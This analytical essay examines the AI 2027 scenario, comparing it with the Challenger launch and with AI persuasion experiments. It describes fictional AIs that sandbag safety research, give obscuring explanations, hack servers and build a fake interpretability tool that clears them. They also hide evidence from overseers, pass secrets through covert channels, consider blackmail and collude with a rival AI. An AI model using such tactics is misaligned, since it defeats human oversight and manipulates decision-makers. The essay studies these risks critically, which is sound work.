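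By December, people outside the company are dismissing warnings about Agent-5 because earlier warnings about AI-designed bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes didn't come true. A forecaster who keeps predicting disasters that don't happen does deserve less trust. But the earlier warnings were about accidents or people misusing AI, so they are little evidence of whether Agent-5 is loyal. The evaluators also found in July that the bioweapon warning was right about what the models could do, and the company's protections may have prevented the disaster. By 2028, people joke about those who warned about AI, and some of those who gave the warnings admit they were wrong.

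### The Challenger launch

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings, a real case in which a foreign rival isn't needed to explain why people went ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber O-rings that keep hot gas inside the boosters. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

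The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the failure to the design of the booster joint. NASA and Thiokol managers had failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. NASA had also played it down in management briefings. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study Challenger because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, but after going through the original records she concluded in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that the launch was a mistake. The engineers who objected the night before the launch had recommended flying for years despite the damage to the seals. Some engineers favoured the launch, and all but two agreed that the analysis against it was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Managers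 who thought the morning launch was unsafe could also have waited for a second launch window that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees.

Vaughan calls the process behind the mistake the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring, analysed it and judged it acceptable. That judgment became the baseline for the next one, so they accepted a little more risk each time without noticing how much their standard had changed. Sometimes they fixed a problem and several good flights followed. In January 1985 they saw the worst damage yet after three very cold nights, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return. By the middle of that year the seals were eroding on every flight, which reassured the engineers because they had predicted it. They also believed that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed.

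The pressure on NASA came from its budget. To win support from Congress, the agency had promised that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, which required frequent launches. The engineers knew without being told that the schedule mattered. Once NASA declared the shuttle operational, the engineers couldn't stop flights to run tests on a hunch that something was wrong, as long as they had good numbers showing that it was safe.

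OpenBrain is similar in several ways. Its staff are used to models that tell small lies and need patches, so another strange result doesn't seem like an emergency. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4, roughly as the second O-ring backed up the first. The researchers need more than circumstantial evidence to justify a pause, while the company can keep going without proving that Agent-4 is safe.

Unlike an O-ring, Agent-4 can change its behaviour to look safer. It becomes more cautious after the vote to avoid proving the worriers right, so a month without incidents is much weaker evidence of safety than a shuttle's safe return. The committee also knows more than NASA's senior officials did. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision hadn't heard about the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely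 that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. In *AI 2027*, the worried researchers make their case to the committee in person but still lose the vote.

### Would catching the AI in the act be enough?

OpenBrain never catches Agent-4 doing anything as blatant as trying to escape. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on using AI safely even if it is misaligned, argued in 2024 that even catching an AI trying to escape might not convince its developer to stop using it. He thinks safety researchers underrate the chance that the first extremely powerful models will scheme fairly obviously and not very well, and their developers will use them anyway, out of irresponsibility or because of massive competitive pressure.

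The argument assumes that escaping is hard. Shlegeris wouldn't be shocked if a scheming model had about a 1 percent chance of getting out each time it tried, even at a fairly irresponsible company. At that rate, the model would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of escaping at least once, so the company would probably catch it many times first. The company could train the model not to try again, but the model may learn too slowly from so few examples to stop. By then, staff might be as used to escape attempts as NASA's engineers were to eroded seals. If so, better detection of scheming wouldn't help much, because the company would already know about it and would instead need ways to limit the damage.

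The most obvious reply is that governments would step in. A model caught trying to escape is much more alarming than an odd probe reading, and officials might respond as they would to a serious military threat. Others in the discussion doubted that the evidence would look so clear from outside. One company would be reporting that its AI would do something terrible in a situation that might never arise, and only some people would believe it. The company might not report it at all. Someone also pointed out that governments responded fairly incompetently to covid, even though that threat was clear. But controlling covid required politically unpopular measures, and no generals were warning that it could kill everyone. Restricting AI might be popular. In *AI 2027*, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July and 25 percent approve, but the President backs it anyway.

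One argument against a pause is that continuing might sometimes be sensible, because a frighteningly powerful model could also speed up safety research, perhaps thirtyfold, if people could make it work under tight control. On this view, a company that keeps using a known schemer isn't necessarily deceiving itself. But the schemer may find it easier to fake progress than to make it, and the people in charge may not be able to tell the difference. OpenBrain has this problem with Agent-4, which deliberately does poor work on the safety research most likely to expose it.

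One participant thought the most likely course was heavy competition with some motivated denial. In that scenario, each time the company catches the model misbehaving, it trains away that example, until nothing obvious is left and everyone can relax. OpenBrain does much the same with its quick fixes. Shlegeris and the others were relying on judgment, since nobody had seen a company in this position. But if they're right that some developers would continue after an escape attempt, it isn't surprising that OpenBrain continues when its evidence of misalignment is much weaker.

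### Bias or an honest mistake

*AI 2027* tells its readers that Agent-4 is scheming, but the committee doesn't know this, so the case that it made an honest mistake is quite good. Both warning signs could be innocent, and earlier models had caused plenty of worry but no catastrophe. Vaughan makes a similar point about Challenger, where signals that looked obvious to investigators had seemed weak or routine to the people interpreting them at the time.

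Psychologists have had the same argument about motivated reasoning in general. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted experiments that seemed to show it, arguing that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. OpenBrain's executives have spent years watching their methods work, as far as they could tell, so they might expect Agent-4 to be safe even if they had no money or power at stake.

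One way to separate bias from error is to change who benefits while keeping the evidence the same. OpenBrain's safety team tests Agent-3 this way in April, asking it to evaluate a plan as OpenBrain's work and then as a competitor's to see whether its opinion changes. Nobody tests the executives this way. If the executives had seen the same noise result and probe alarms from a rival's model and demanded that the rival shut it down, that would be good evidence of bias.

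AI 2027 shows the company's leadership using two standards of evidence. In September and October, they keep using Agent-4 despite two warning signs and a set of worrying experiments. After the vote to keep using it, a few quick fixes are enough to reassure them, although the same experiments give good reason to distrust those fixes. An honest sceptic who thought the warning signs were unreliable should have been just as unimpressed when they stopped, and would have wanted a better test, such as the questioning that exposes Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. The leadership doesn't seem to look for one.

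The vote could easily have been an honest mistake. The company's later behaviour looks much more like motivated reasoning, and the phrase "all-too-easily convinced" suggests that this reading is intended. AI 2027 gives only the vote's total, not who voted which way. If the six who voted to continue were mostly OpenBrain executives and defence officials with a lot to lose, and the four against had little at stake, bias would be a better explanation of the vote as well.

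## How the AI wins trust in AI 2027, and what persuasion experiments show

OpenBrain's leaders could have misjudged Agent-4 on their own, but the AIs contributed to the mistake. Their influence starts with flattery in the spring of 2027 and ends with advice about war in 2028. Some of it is persuasion, and there are now good experiments on how well AI persuades people, but much of it works in other ways.

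### Flattery and useful advice before the vote

In the AI Futures Project's account, Agent-3 already misleads people in April 2027, though it isn't plotting against anyone. It tells white lies to please its users and covers up its failures. It makes dull experimental results look exciting with the same statistical tricks that human scientists use, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents the data. The training works on machine-learning tasks with clear answers, because researchers can tell which replies are honest and reward those. When nobody can check the answer, Agent-3 still tells people what they want to hear. Asked about politics, it gives the middle position of news outlets and educated elites. If it knows that the person disagrees with that position, it takes the person's side instead.

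Nobody can check an opinion about the AI race either. When OpenBrain's staff ask for one, Agent-3 admits to some serious theoretical concerns and adds that "in practice current methods seem to be working well so far". This is almost exactly what the company already believes, but it sounds measured, so an employee could easily take it as a second opinion from a very clever colleague. Agent-3 would probably have been gloomy if the company had been, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the company is right. A franker answer might also have revealed how Agent-3 is misaligned.

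In June OpenBrain starts asking Agent-3 how to allocate its resources and manage its relationship with the government. The staff are sceptical at first, but relax as Agent-3 builds up a good record on short-term decisions. That record is a good reason to trust its advice about next week's experiments, but much less reason to trust its advice about how fast to build Agent-4, because nobody will know for a long time whether that advice was good. Agent-3's flattery also does the most damage on long-term decisions like this.

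Outside the company, some people are growing fond of AI. By July, a tenth of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend.

The President is warier, and in August he worries that the AIs may be sucking up to him as people do before they betray him. OpenBrain reassures him by saying that its systems are fully obedient after extensive testing. Humans also make the case for continuing in the October debate, and the story doesn't show Agent-4 lobbying any of them.

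Before the vote, Agent-4 has to impress another AI, Agent-3, which helps to grade its behaviour during training and tests its loyalty afterwards. The loyalty tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Agent-3 doesn't think very hard about whether the humans are getting an accurate picture, though it isn't helping Agent-4 to cheat.

### Confusing explanations and a fake tool

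After the vote, when people ask Agent-4 to explain the research that the weaker AIs have flagged, it claims that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. In a note to the story, the AI Futures Project says that some of the research, though not all of it, really is beyond human understanding. Because the excuse is partly true, a researcher who can't follow an explanation can't tell whether Agent-4 is being obscure on purpose.

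The confusing explanations don't persuade the alignment team, which only becomes more suspicious. But they do hide from the team the methods that might have let it control the AI.

In the slowdown ending, people get past the excuse by cross-examining copies of Agent-4. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate frozen copies from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. All the copies say that the techniques are too complicated, because that is the simplest lie and each can settle on it alone. But they can't agree on details without talking to each other, so they contradict one another when the researchers keep asking. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's mind and was hiding the answer. This approach needs questioners who know the subject well, since others, such as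 a committee of sceptical politicians, would probably run out of follow-up questions.

Agent-4 may also rely on hacking. The AI Futures Project thinks Agent-4 could probably break into some of the servers it runs on, and might then control what the human teams see on their screens.

Agent-5 arrives in November. By reading the company's emails and Slack messages, it learns how the Oversight Committee thinks and therefore which evidence to hide from its members. It also produces prototypes and visualisations of what it could do with more autonomy, such as running power plants more efficiently, inventing profitable products, lobbying the government for OpenBrain and carrying out untraceable cyberattacks on China. These may be honest, since Agent-5 probably could do all of it, but the committee is still getting a false account of the risks.

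The worst of the false evidence is the fake interpretability tool, which passes every test and then wrongly clears Agent-5. An invented example shows how far it could mislead someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 14 percent chance that Agent-5 is scheming, the estimate reached earlier for Agent-4 after its warning signs went away. The member believes that the tool clears a harmless model 99 percent of the time and a schemer only 5 percent of the time, and has test results to support this. When the tool clears Agent-5, Bayes' rule gives

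odds after the result = (0.14 ÷ 0.86) × (0.05 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.008

so the member's estimate falls to about 0.8 percent. But the tool would have cleared Agent-5 whatever it was thinking. The result carries no information, and the estimate should still be 14 percent. With the starting numbers in the break-even model, where the threshold was 6.25 percent, the member switches from stopping to continuing without making any error of logic.

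To discover the trick, somebody would have to test the tool on a version of Agent-5 that they already knew was scheming, or build another tool without Agent-5's help. OpenBrain's staff can do neither well. They can still read all the code, since Agent-5 considers it too risky to show them a fake version, but they can't understand it. Agent-5 also designed much of the system that monitors it. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist, because they have to argue that the tool works on every model except Agent-5.

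### An adviser that officials don't want to lose

By December, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly. It appears on video as a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. The AI Futures Project compares the prospect of losing it to losing a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend.

The laptop comparison is about usefulness and the friend comparison is about attachment, but usefulness alone might be enough to make people depend on Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a series of safer models. By February 2028 the CEO runs most decisions past one of them, Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. It has reports ready on the hundred questions they are most likely to ask. Leaders rely heavily on a useful adviser in both endings, so their reliance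 on Agent-5 doesn't show whether it has manipulated them or whether it is loyal.

Agent-5 slants its advice to serve its own interests. Critics notice that it seems to play down arguments for anything against those interests, but their evidence is only circumstantial, and nobody listens. Agent-5 also arranges deals, telling one official what a senator wants and suggesting that the senator might help in return. Both politicians may be pleased, and Agent-5 gains by choosing which deals to suggest.

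A human lobbyist can do this too, but Agent-5 knows far more. Within a few months, it knows everything important happening in OpenBrain and the government. Some copies run on isolated, extra-secure computers so that officials can discuss classified matters with them, and Agent-5 has created hidden ways for those copies to pass secrets to the rest. This knowledge would also allow blackmail. The AI Futures Project says Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it.

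Agent-5 rarely needs to threaten anyone. People who refuse to use it on principle get called luddites, and those who just haven't got round to it get called dinosaurs, but Agent-5 itself is gracious to everybody. Even many of its remaining critics soften after long conversations with it.

Before Agent-5's public release in 2028, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. The AI Futures Project says in a note that this one is actually true. The safety case doesn't address whether Agent-5 has plans of its own, though an inattentive person might think it did. A sceptic who objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases is told that the cases look convincing and nothing bad has happened.

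In 2028 Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China is using AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises to supply weapons to counter them within a few months. Senior officers are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop, but they do it. In Beijing the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the warning is true when Agent-5 first gives it. It soon becomes true because each country arms itself against the other, and by 2029 both are full of new weapons. An American intelligence officer who checked would find real Chinese drones, but wouldn't find out that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have agreed to support each other against the humans. American and Chinese generals would probably have suspected this only if they had compared the advice they were getting.

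### Which of these tactics are persuasion

Some of these tactics fit the earlier definition of persuasion better than others.

| What the AI does | Kind of influence | Is it persuasion? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 flatters staff and echoes their view of the race | Personal appeal and argument | Yes | A good guess at what the listener believes |
| Agent-3 advises on strategy | Useful advice | Yes | A record of being right |
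| Agent-4 gives confusing explanations | Concealment | Mostly not | Research that humans can't follow unaided |
| Agent-5 shows what it could do with more autonomy | Argument | Yes | Fast, skilled engineering |
| Agent-5 keeps alarming evidence from the committee | Selected evidence | Partly | Control over the monitoring |
| Agent-5 builds the fake tool | Fabricated evidence | No | Expertise in how AI minds work |
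| Agent-5 becomes officials' companion and adviser | Emotional attachment and useful advice | Yes | Time with them every day |
| Agent-5 trades favours | Advice and bargaining | Partly | Knowledge of what each politician wants |
| Agent-5 may blackmail an official | Threat | No | Secrets |
| Agent-5 warns of Chinese weapons | Argument | Yes | A Chinese AI giving the matching warning |

Showing the committee selected evidence is only partly persuasion, because Agent-5 has so much influence over the monitoring that the committee can't easily get the missing facts elsewhere.

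Several tactics in the last column depend more on Agent-5's position than on its eloquence. AI 2027 says the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist would be enough for the story, which may be true of the flattery and the arguments. But Agent-5 also builds the fake tool and reads the whole government's mail, which a typical lobbyist couldn't do.

### Experiments with AI and expert human persuaders

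Experiments can test the persuasion part, though with weaker AIs and much lower stakes. The revised version of the study of 18,978 conversations mentioned earlier includes a follow-up survey. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments they ran on 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the position. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. After the conversation, each person rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

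The human persuaders had plenty of reason to try hard. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament competitors. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten positions and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
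| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, check how far each of their old conversations had changed the other person's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. The coaching helped them by about 1 point, which could be chance. Among people who first opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans.

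The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to either an AI or a fundraiser whose firm had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. They gave about 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a fundraiser and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

Clark covered the first version of the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 462* in June and called the results definitive. They are more or less definitive for the minutes after a conversation. In September the researchers surveyed the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months.

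### More claims, true or false

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more.

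Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. These results don't mean that an AI has to lie to be persuasive. Some of the models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

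An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examined what makes some AIs more persuasive than others. It had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and tested eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of checkable information accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion across models.

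Training for persuasion also worked. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they generated at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

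That resembles what happens to Agent-3, although OpenBrain isn't trying to build a persuader. It rewards Agent-3 for impressive results and for answers that look honest, and where nobody can check the answers, Agent-3 gets better at looking good. In the experiments, rewarding a model for changing people's minds similarly made it less accurate.

Two other findings count against the idea that an AI could talk anyone into anything. First, persuasiveness rose by only about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, about 48 times the estimate for GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI model in the study. On that trend, the increase would add less than 3 points. However, the trend wasn't reliable even among the commercial models, and it is a poor guide to Agent-5, which owes much of its ability to better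 algorithms. Second, tailoring arguments to the listener hardly helped, adding less than half a point on average when the researchers gave models people's starting opinions or trained them on details such as age and party.

Agent-5 might do better because it has years of its listeners' emails, not just their age and party. But the result suggests that using personal information to manipulate people matters less than people often assume, at least for winning an argument. Agent-5's files would be more useful for working out what to offer a senator.

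### What carries over to a committee that has been warned

The Oversight Committee should be harder to persuade than these participants, because its members know that Agent-5 is an AI and researchers have told them that its predecessor may be scheming. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in earlier research. But such a label only identifies the author. A warning that the author may be trying to take over the world should put people more on guard, and these experiments didn't test that kind of warning.

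Committee members also know more about the subject and have more to lose than the experiment's participants did. Among people who already knew more about the issue, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points instead of 7.0, so knowledge reduced the advantage but didn't remove it. The experiment offered a £1 bonus, while the committee's decision affects the future of humanity. The closest result on a weightier choice comes from a 2025 study in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in this study, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is much less than the effects on British policy, though the studies aren't directly comparable. People presumably hold firmer views about Donald Trump than about most policies, and a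 committee member who has publicly defended a position on Agent-4 may be firmer still.

A small shift can still matter if someone is undecided. With a break-even point of 6.25 percent, a member who thinks there is an 8 percent chance of misalignment will vote to continue after lowering that estimate by 2 points, while one who starts at 30 percent has to lower it by nearly 24. The experiments measured agreement on a scale, not probability, so we can't infer from them how far a member's estimate would likely move. An AI that is somewhat better than the best human advocates could win a close vote but fail to sway a seriously alarmed committee.

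Even a temporary effect could matter, because a committee that gives Agent-5 more autonomy in November may be unable to take it back in May, when the persuasion has worn off. Agent-5 also talks to officials for hours every day, so the effect might never fade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people just get used to them.

In each of the experimental conversations, people also heard only one side of the argument, from a stranger. The October committee hears both sides in person, which should protect it. By December, Agent-5 is an adviser that officials know and like, while the worried researchers are strangers to them, with about ten people to write memos. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, Agent-5 can answer each memo with more claims than anybody has time to check.

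The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests a partial remedy. A committee could accept only short written briefings from Agent-5, at the speed of a human adviser, and give Agent-5's human critics equal time to reply. Agent-5 would still be at least as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, and the committee would lose the speed that makes the AI so useful.

None of this would help much against the fake tool, which passes the tests that OpenBrain's experts can run.

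### Buterin's proposal for defensive AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes that people defend themselves against persuasive AI with AIs that run on their own devices and are explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less superintelligent analyst on their side. He mentions a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone as an early example, and thinks protection against scams could create a market for more. He would also like people to get their information from more varied sources, so that no single AI can shape what everybody hears.

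Buterin admits that getting such tools to everyone would be very difficult on *AI 2027*'s schedule. But if a few politicians, civil servants and programmers make the important decisions, protecting them might be enough, and many people in those jobs already consult several AIs. He also thinks the scenario is unfair to the defenders, since it gives the leading AI astonishing new powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same.

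Kokotajlo replied that the analysts wouldn't exist. No other American company in the story has an AI that is both nearly as capable as Agent-5 and trustworthy. DeepCent might have a capable enough one, but DeepCent has been racing just as hard and its AI is misaligned too. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyst anyway, and he thinks they would be right not to. Academics or small companies might eventually learn to make a loyal AI of about human ability, but by then it would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might be working to obstruct them.

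Others in the discussion also argued against Buterin. One said that even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked why, if defences were going to keep pace with threats, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage.

In the story, DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought Kokotajlo's side was too quick to assume that an AI would do this. He argued that humans could reward an AI for exposing the others, and could make more believable promises than an AI that is breaking the law. Lukas Finnveden doubted that humans would offer enough. He also thought that once AIs were much smarter than people,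 we would probably be unable to judge whether an AI informing on the others was telling the truth.

Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for 2028, when the only AIs that could check Agent-5 have reasons not to, but it is weaker for the autumn of 2027. Agent-3 is not especially honest, but it isn't scheming, and it finds the first evidence against Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker models then read all the messages and help the alignment team find lies. This is roughly the kind of defensive AI Buterin wants. Although the defenders are much less intelligent than Agent-4, it works because people first took away Agent-4's private channel.

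An analyst like that could also have told committee members which arguments Agent-5 was leaving out of its advice. It probably couldn't have exposed the fake tool, because no weaker model understands Agent-5's mind well enough. The committee would also have needed to set up the analyst before Agent-5 was designing the monitoring.

The committee in the slowdown ending also lets all its members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. It does this to stop members from plotting against each other, but the rule might also make it hard for an AI to tell different members different things.

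## Which causes each decision in AI 2027 depends on

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people give in to AI at least eight times between September 2027 and early 2030. The story shows no AI lobbying them before the first two decisions, and by the last one they have no rival left to fear, so neither persuasion nor race pressure can explain all eight.

For each decision, the table below keeps the story as it stood just beforehand and changes one thing. Without the Chinese rival, DeepCent is years behind and the Americans know it, though OpenBrain still has American competitors. (The pressure from those competitors varies between stories. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain.) Without the leaders' stake, the decision is made by people who are equally well informed but have no money,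 power or reputation to lose by stopping. Without AI persuasion, the AIs still do their work and can still hide and fake evidence, but they don't argue for themselves, advise on their own role or befriend officials.

The answers are judgments, and some could easily be wrong. The last column follows the authors' view that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance.

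| Decision | Without the Chinese rival | Without the leaders' stake | Without AI persuasion | Could humans still have kept control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Agent-4 in use, September 2027 | Probably changes | Might change | Stays the same | Yes |
| Voting to continue, October | Probably changes | Probably changes | Stays the same | Yes |
| Deploying Agent-5 inside OpenBrain, November | Might change | Might change | Probably stays the same | Perhaps |
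| Giving Agent-5 more autonomy, November | Changes in part | Might change | Might come later | Perhaps |
| Refusing the Chinese offer, November | No offer to refuse | Probably changes | Probably stays the same | Perhaps |
| Taking humans out of military control, 2028 | Changes | Probably stays the same | Probably changes | Probably not |
| Accepting the joint successor AI, 2029 | No deal to accept | Probably stays the same | Might change | No |
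| Giving up land, 2030 | Stays the same | Might change | Probably changes | No |

The table has no column for honest evidence because the answer would be much the same in every row. If the committee had known what Agent-4 and Agent-5 wanted, it would probably have stopped them, as OpenBrain stops Agent-4 in the slowdown ending once investigators find out.

In September, OpenBrain's leaders reject the safety team's plan because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close. Although circumstantial evidence is a fair reason not to scrap a model, it is a poor reason not to test it for another month unless the delay threatens OpenBrain's lead. Without DeepCent it wouldn't, since the American competitors are about six months behind. It is harder to judge how much the executives' personal stake affects the decision, because people without one might have been just as frightened of China.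 That stake probably matters more in October, when company leaders sit on a committee that is almost evenly split.

### Two votes out of ten

In the slowdown ending, the committee has the same evidence about the same AI, and DeepCent is still two months behind, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The AI Futures Project attributes this vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment.

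At least two members must have voted differently, since one switch would only have produced a tie. If exactly two did, then four members would vote to stop in either ending, despite hearing that China might take the lead, four would vote to continue in either, and two could go either way. Race pressure is equally strong in both endings, so it doesn't determine the outcome. But fear of China could still be why the vote is close. Without it, some of the four who always continue might have voted to stop.

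Public pressure changes what leaders stand to lose. A politician who expects angry voters has something to lose by continuing, which offsets some of what executives and defence officials lose by stopping. In the break-even model, this loss counts against continuing, while fear of misalignment raises p. Either can make leaders more willing to stop, even if they remain just as worried about China.

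The committee also votes for a fairly modest step, which is to restrict and investigate Agent-4. OpenBrain doesn't shut it down until the questioning of its copies has exposed its lies. The AI Futures Project explains in a note that this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leadership and would have been "far more than enough" for most people. So even in the good ending, the company's leaders want more proof than most people would. That supports counting the leaders' stake as one cause of the October decision.

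Slowing down means replacing Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, with Safer-1, which speeds it up 20-fold. In November, as DeepCent catches up, the President persuades the heads of the five main trailing American companies to give up their own projects in return for a place in OpenBrain's, and OpenBrain buys most of their computing power. OpenBrain has still lost its lead by December, as people had warned in October it would if it slowed down. With the extra computing power, and some help from cyberattacks on DeepCent, it slowly pulls ahead again by February without military strikes or a treaty.

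China's leaders face a harder version of the October decision. They know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model is misaligned too, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick way of making it safe. The government "succumbs to wishful thinking" and picks a method that everyone present thinks will probably work. This is probably the clearest case in *AI 2027* of race pressure causing capitulation. Motivated reasoning contributes, because the leaders need a method that won't slow them down and so have a strong reason to believe in one. The story doesn't show an AI persuading them.

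### The decisions of November 2027

By November the committee believes that things are probably fine. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally "after some debate on alignment and control issues", but AI 2027 doesn't describe the debate. Without competition from China, the doubters might have won more time. But people who think an AI is safe don't need pressure from a foreign rival to use it, especially when it is the best AI researcher in existence.

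The decision to give Agent-5 autonomy is harder to assign to a single cause because Agent-5 offers several things at once. Without China, the cyberattacks would have no target and the defence research would be much less urgent, so the committee would probably have granted less autonomy. It would still have wanted the profitable products and the more efficient power plants. Those might have been enough for Agent-5, which could have used success in business to earn trust elsewhere. If Agent-5 hadn't made its own case, OpenBrain's executives would presumably have made it some weeks later, with worse visualisations. The delay could have mattered because the alignment team was getting more suspicious.

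The slowdown ending helps show what the refusal of the Chinese offer depends on. In that ending, China again wants a mutual slowdown in December 2027 and is considering war if it can't get one. Engineers on both sides think compliance could be checked by technical means, but neither government is convinced and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing. In February 2028 the President asks the apparently loyal Safer-3 how to proceed. It sets out three strategies, one of them a compromise with China that would lower the risk of war and give people more time. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses the strategy summed up as "We win, they lose", which is to race.

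In the slowdown ending, an American president turns down a compromise without any sign that the AI has manipulated him, so the refusal in the race ending probably doesn't depend on Agent-5's persuasion either. It might depend on who advises him. OpenBrain's leaders talk him out of the treaty in the race ending, and in the slowdown ending he consults a committee on which technology executives hold about half the seats. A president whose advisers had nothing to gain might have accepted, though national pride and distrust of China would remain.

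### After the last chance

The generals' decision in 2028 to take humans out of the loop depends on both rivalry with China and persuasion by Agent-5. Agent-5 would have no threat to warn them about if China were not a rival. Human analysts might eventually have reached the same conclusion without Agent-5's warnings, but by then they would have been watching a build-up that the AIs on both sides had encouraged. The two causes are no longer separate at this stage, because the AIs are producing a good part of the race pressure. The generals seem to have little to gain personally.

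In 2029 the two countries end the arms race and replace both of their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The superintelligences propose the idea and design the new AI and its hardware, and international monitors watch the Americans replace Agent-5 on all their chips. The monitors can presumably confirm which program is running, but not what its goals are. The humans accept because they are tired of living with a growing stockpile of weapons, which is a sensible reason. They might have accepted a similar plan from human diplomats, who would at least not have been working for the AIs.

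By 2030 the robot economy has filled its special zones and much of the ocean, and it needs the land where people live. Consensus-1 has no rival, so nobody can claim that refusing would help China. Consensus-1 gets permission because trillions of dollars are at stake and it controls government and the media. AI 2027 suggests the request would have met resistance earlier. Better-informed officials might have refused, but everyone knows by then that the AIs could overpower humanity, so refusing probably wouldn't have stopped the expansion. This isn't strictly capitulation as defined earlier, because the people giving permission no longer have the power to withhold it.

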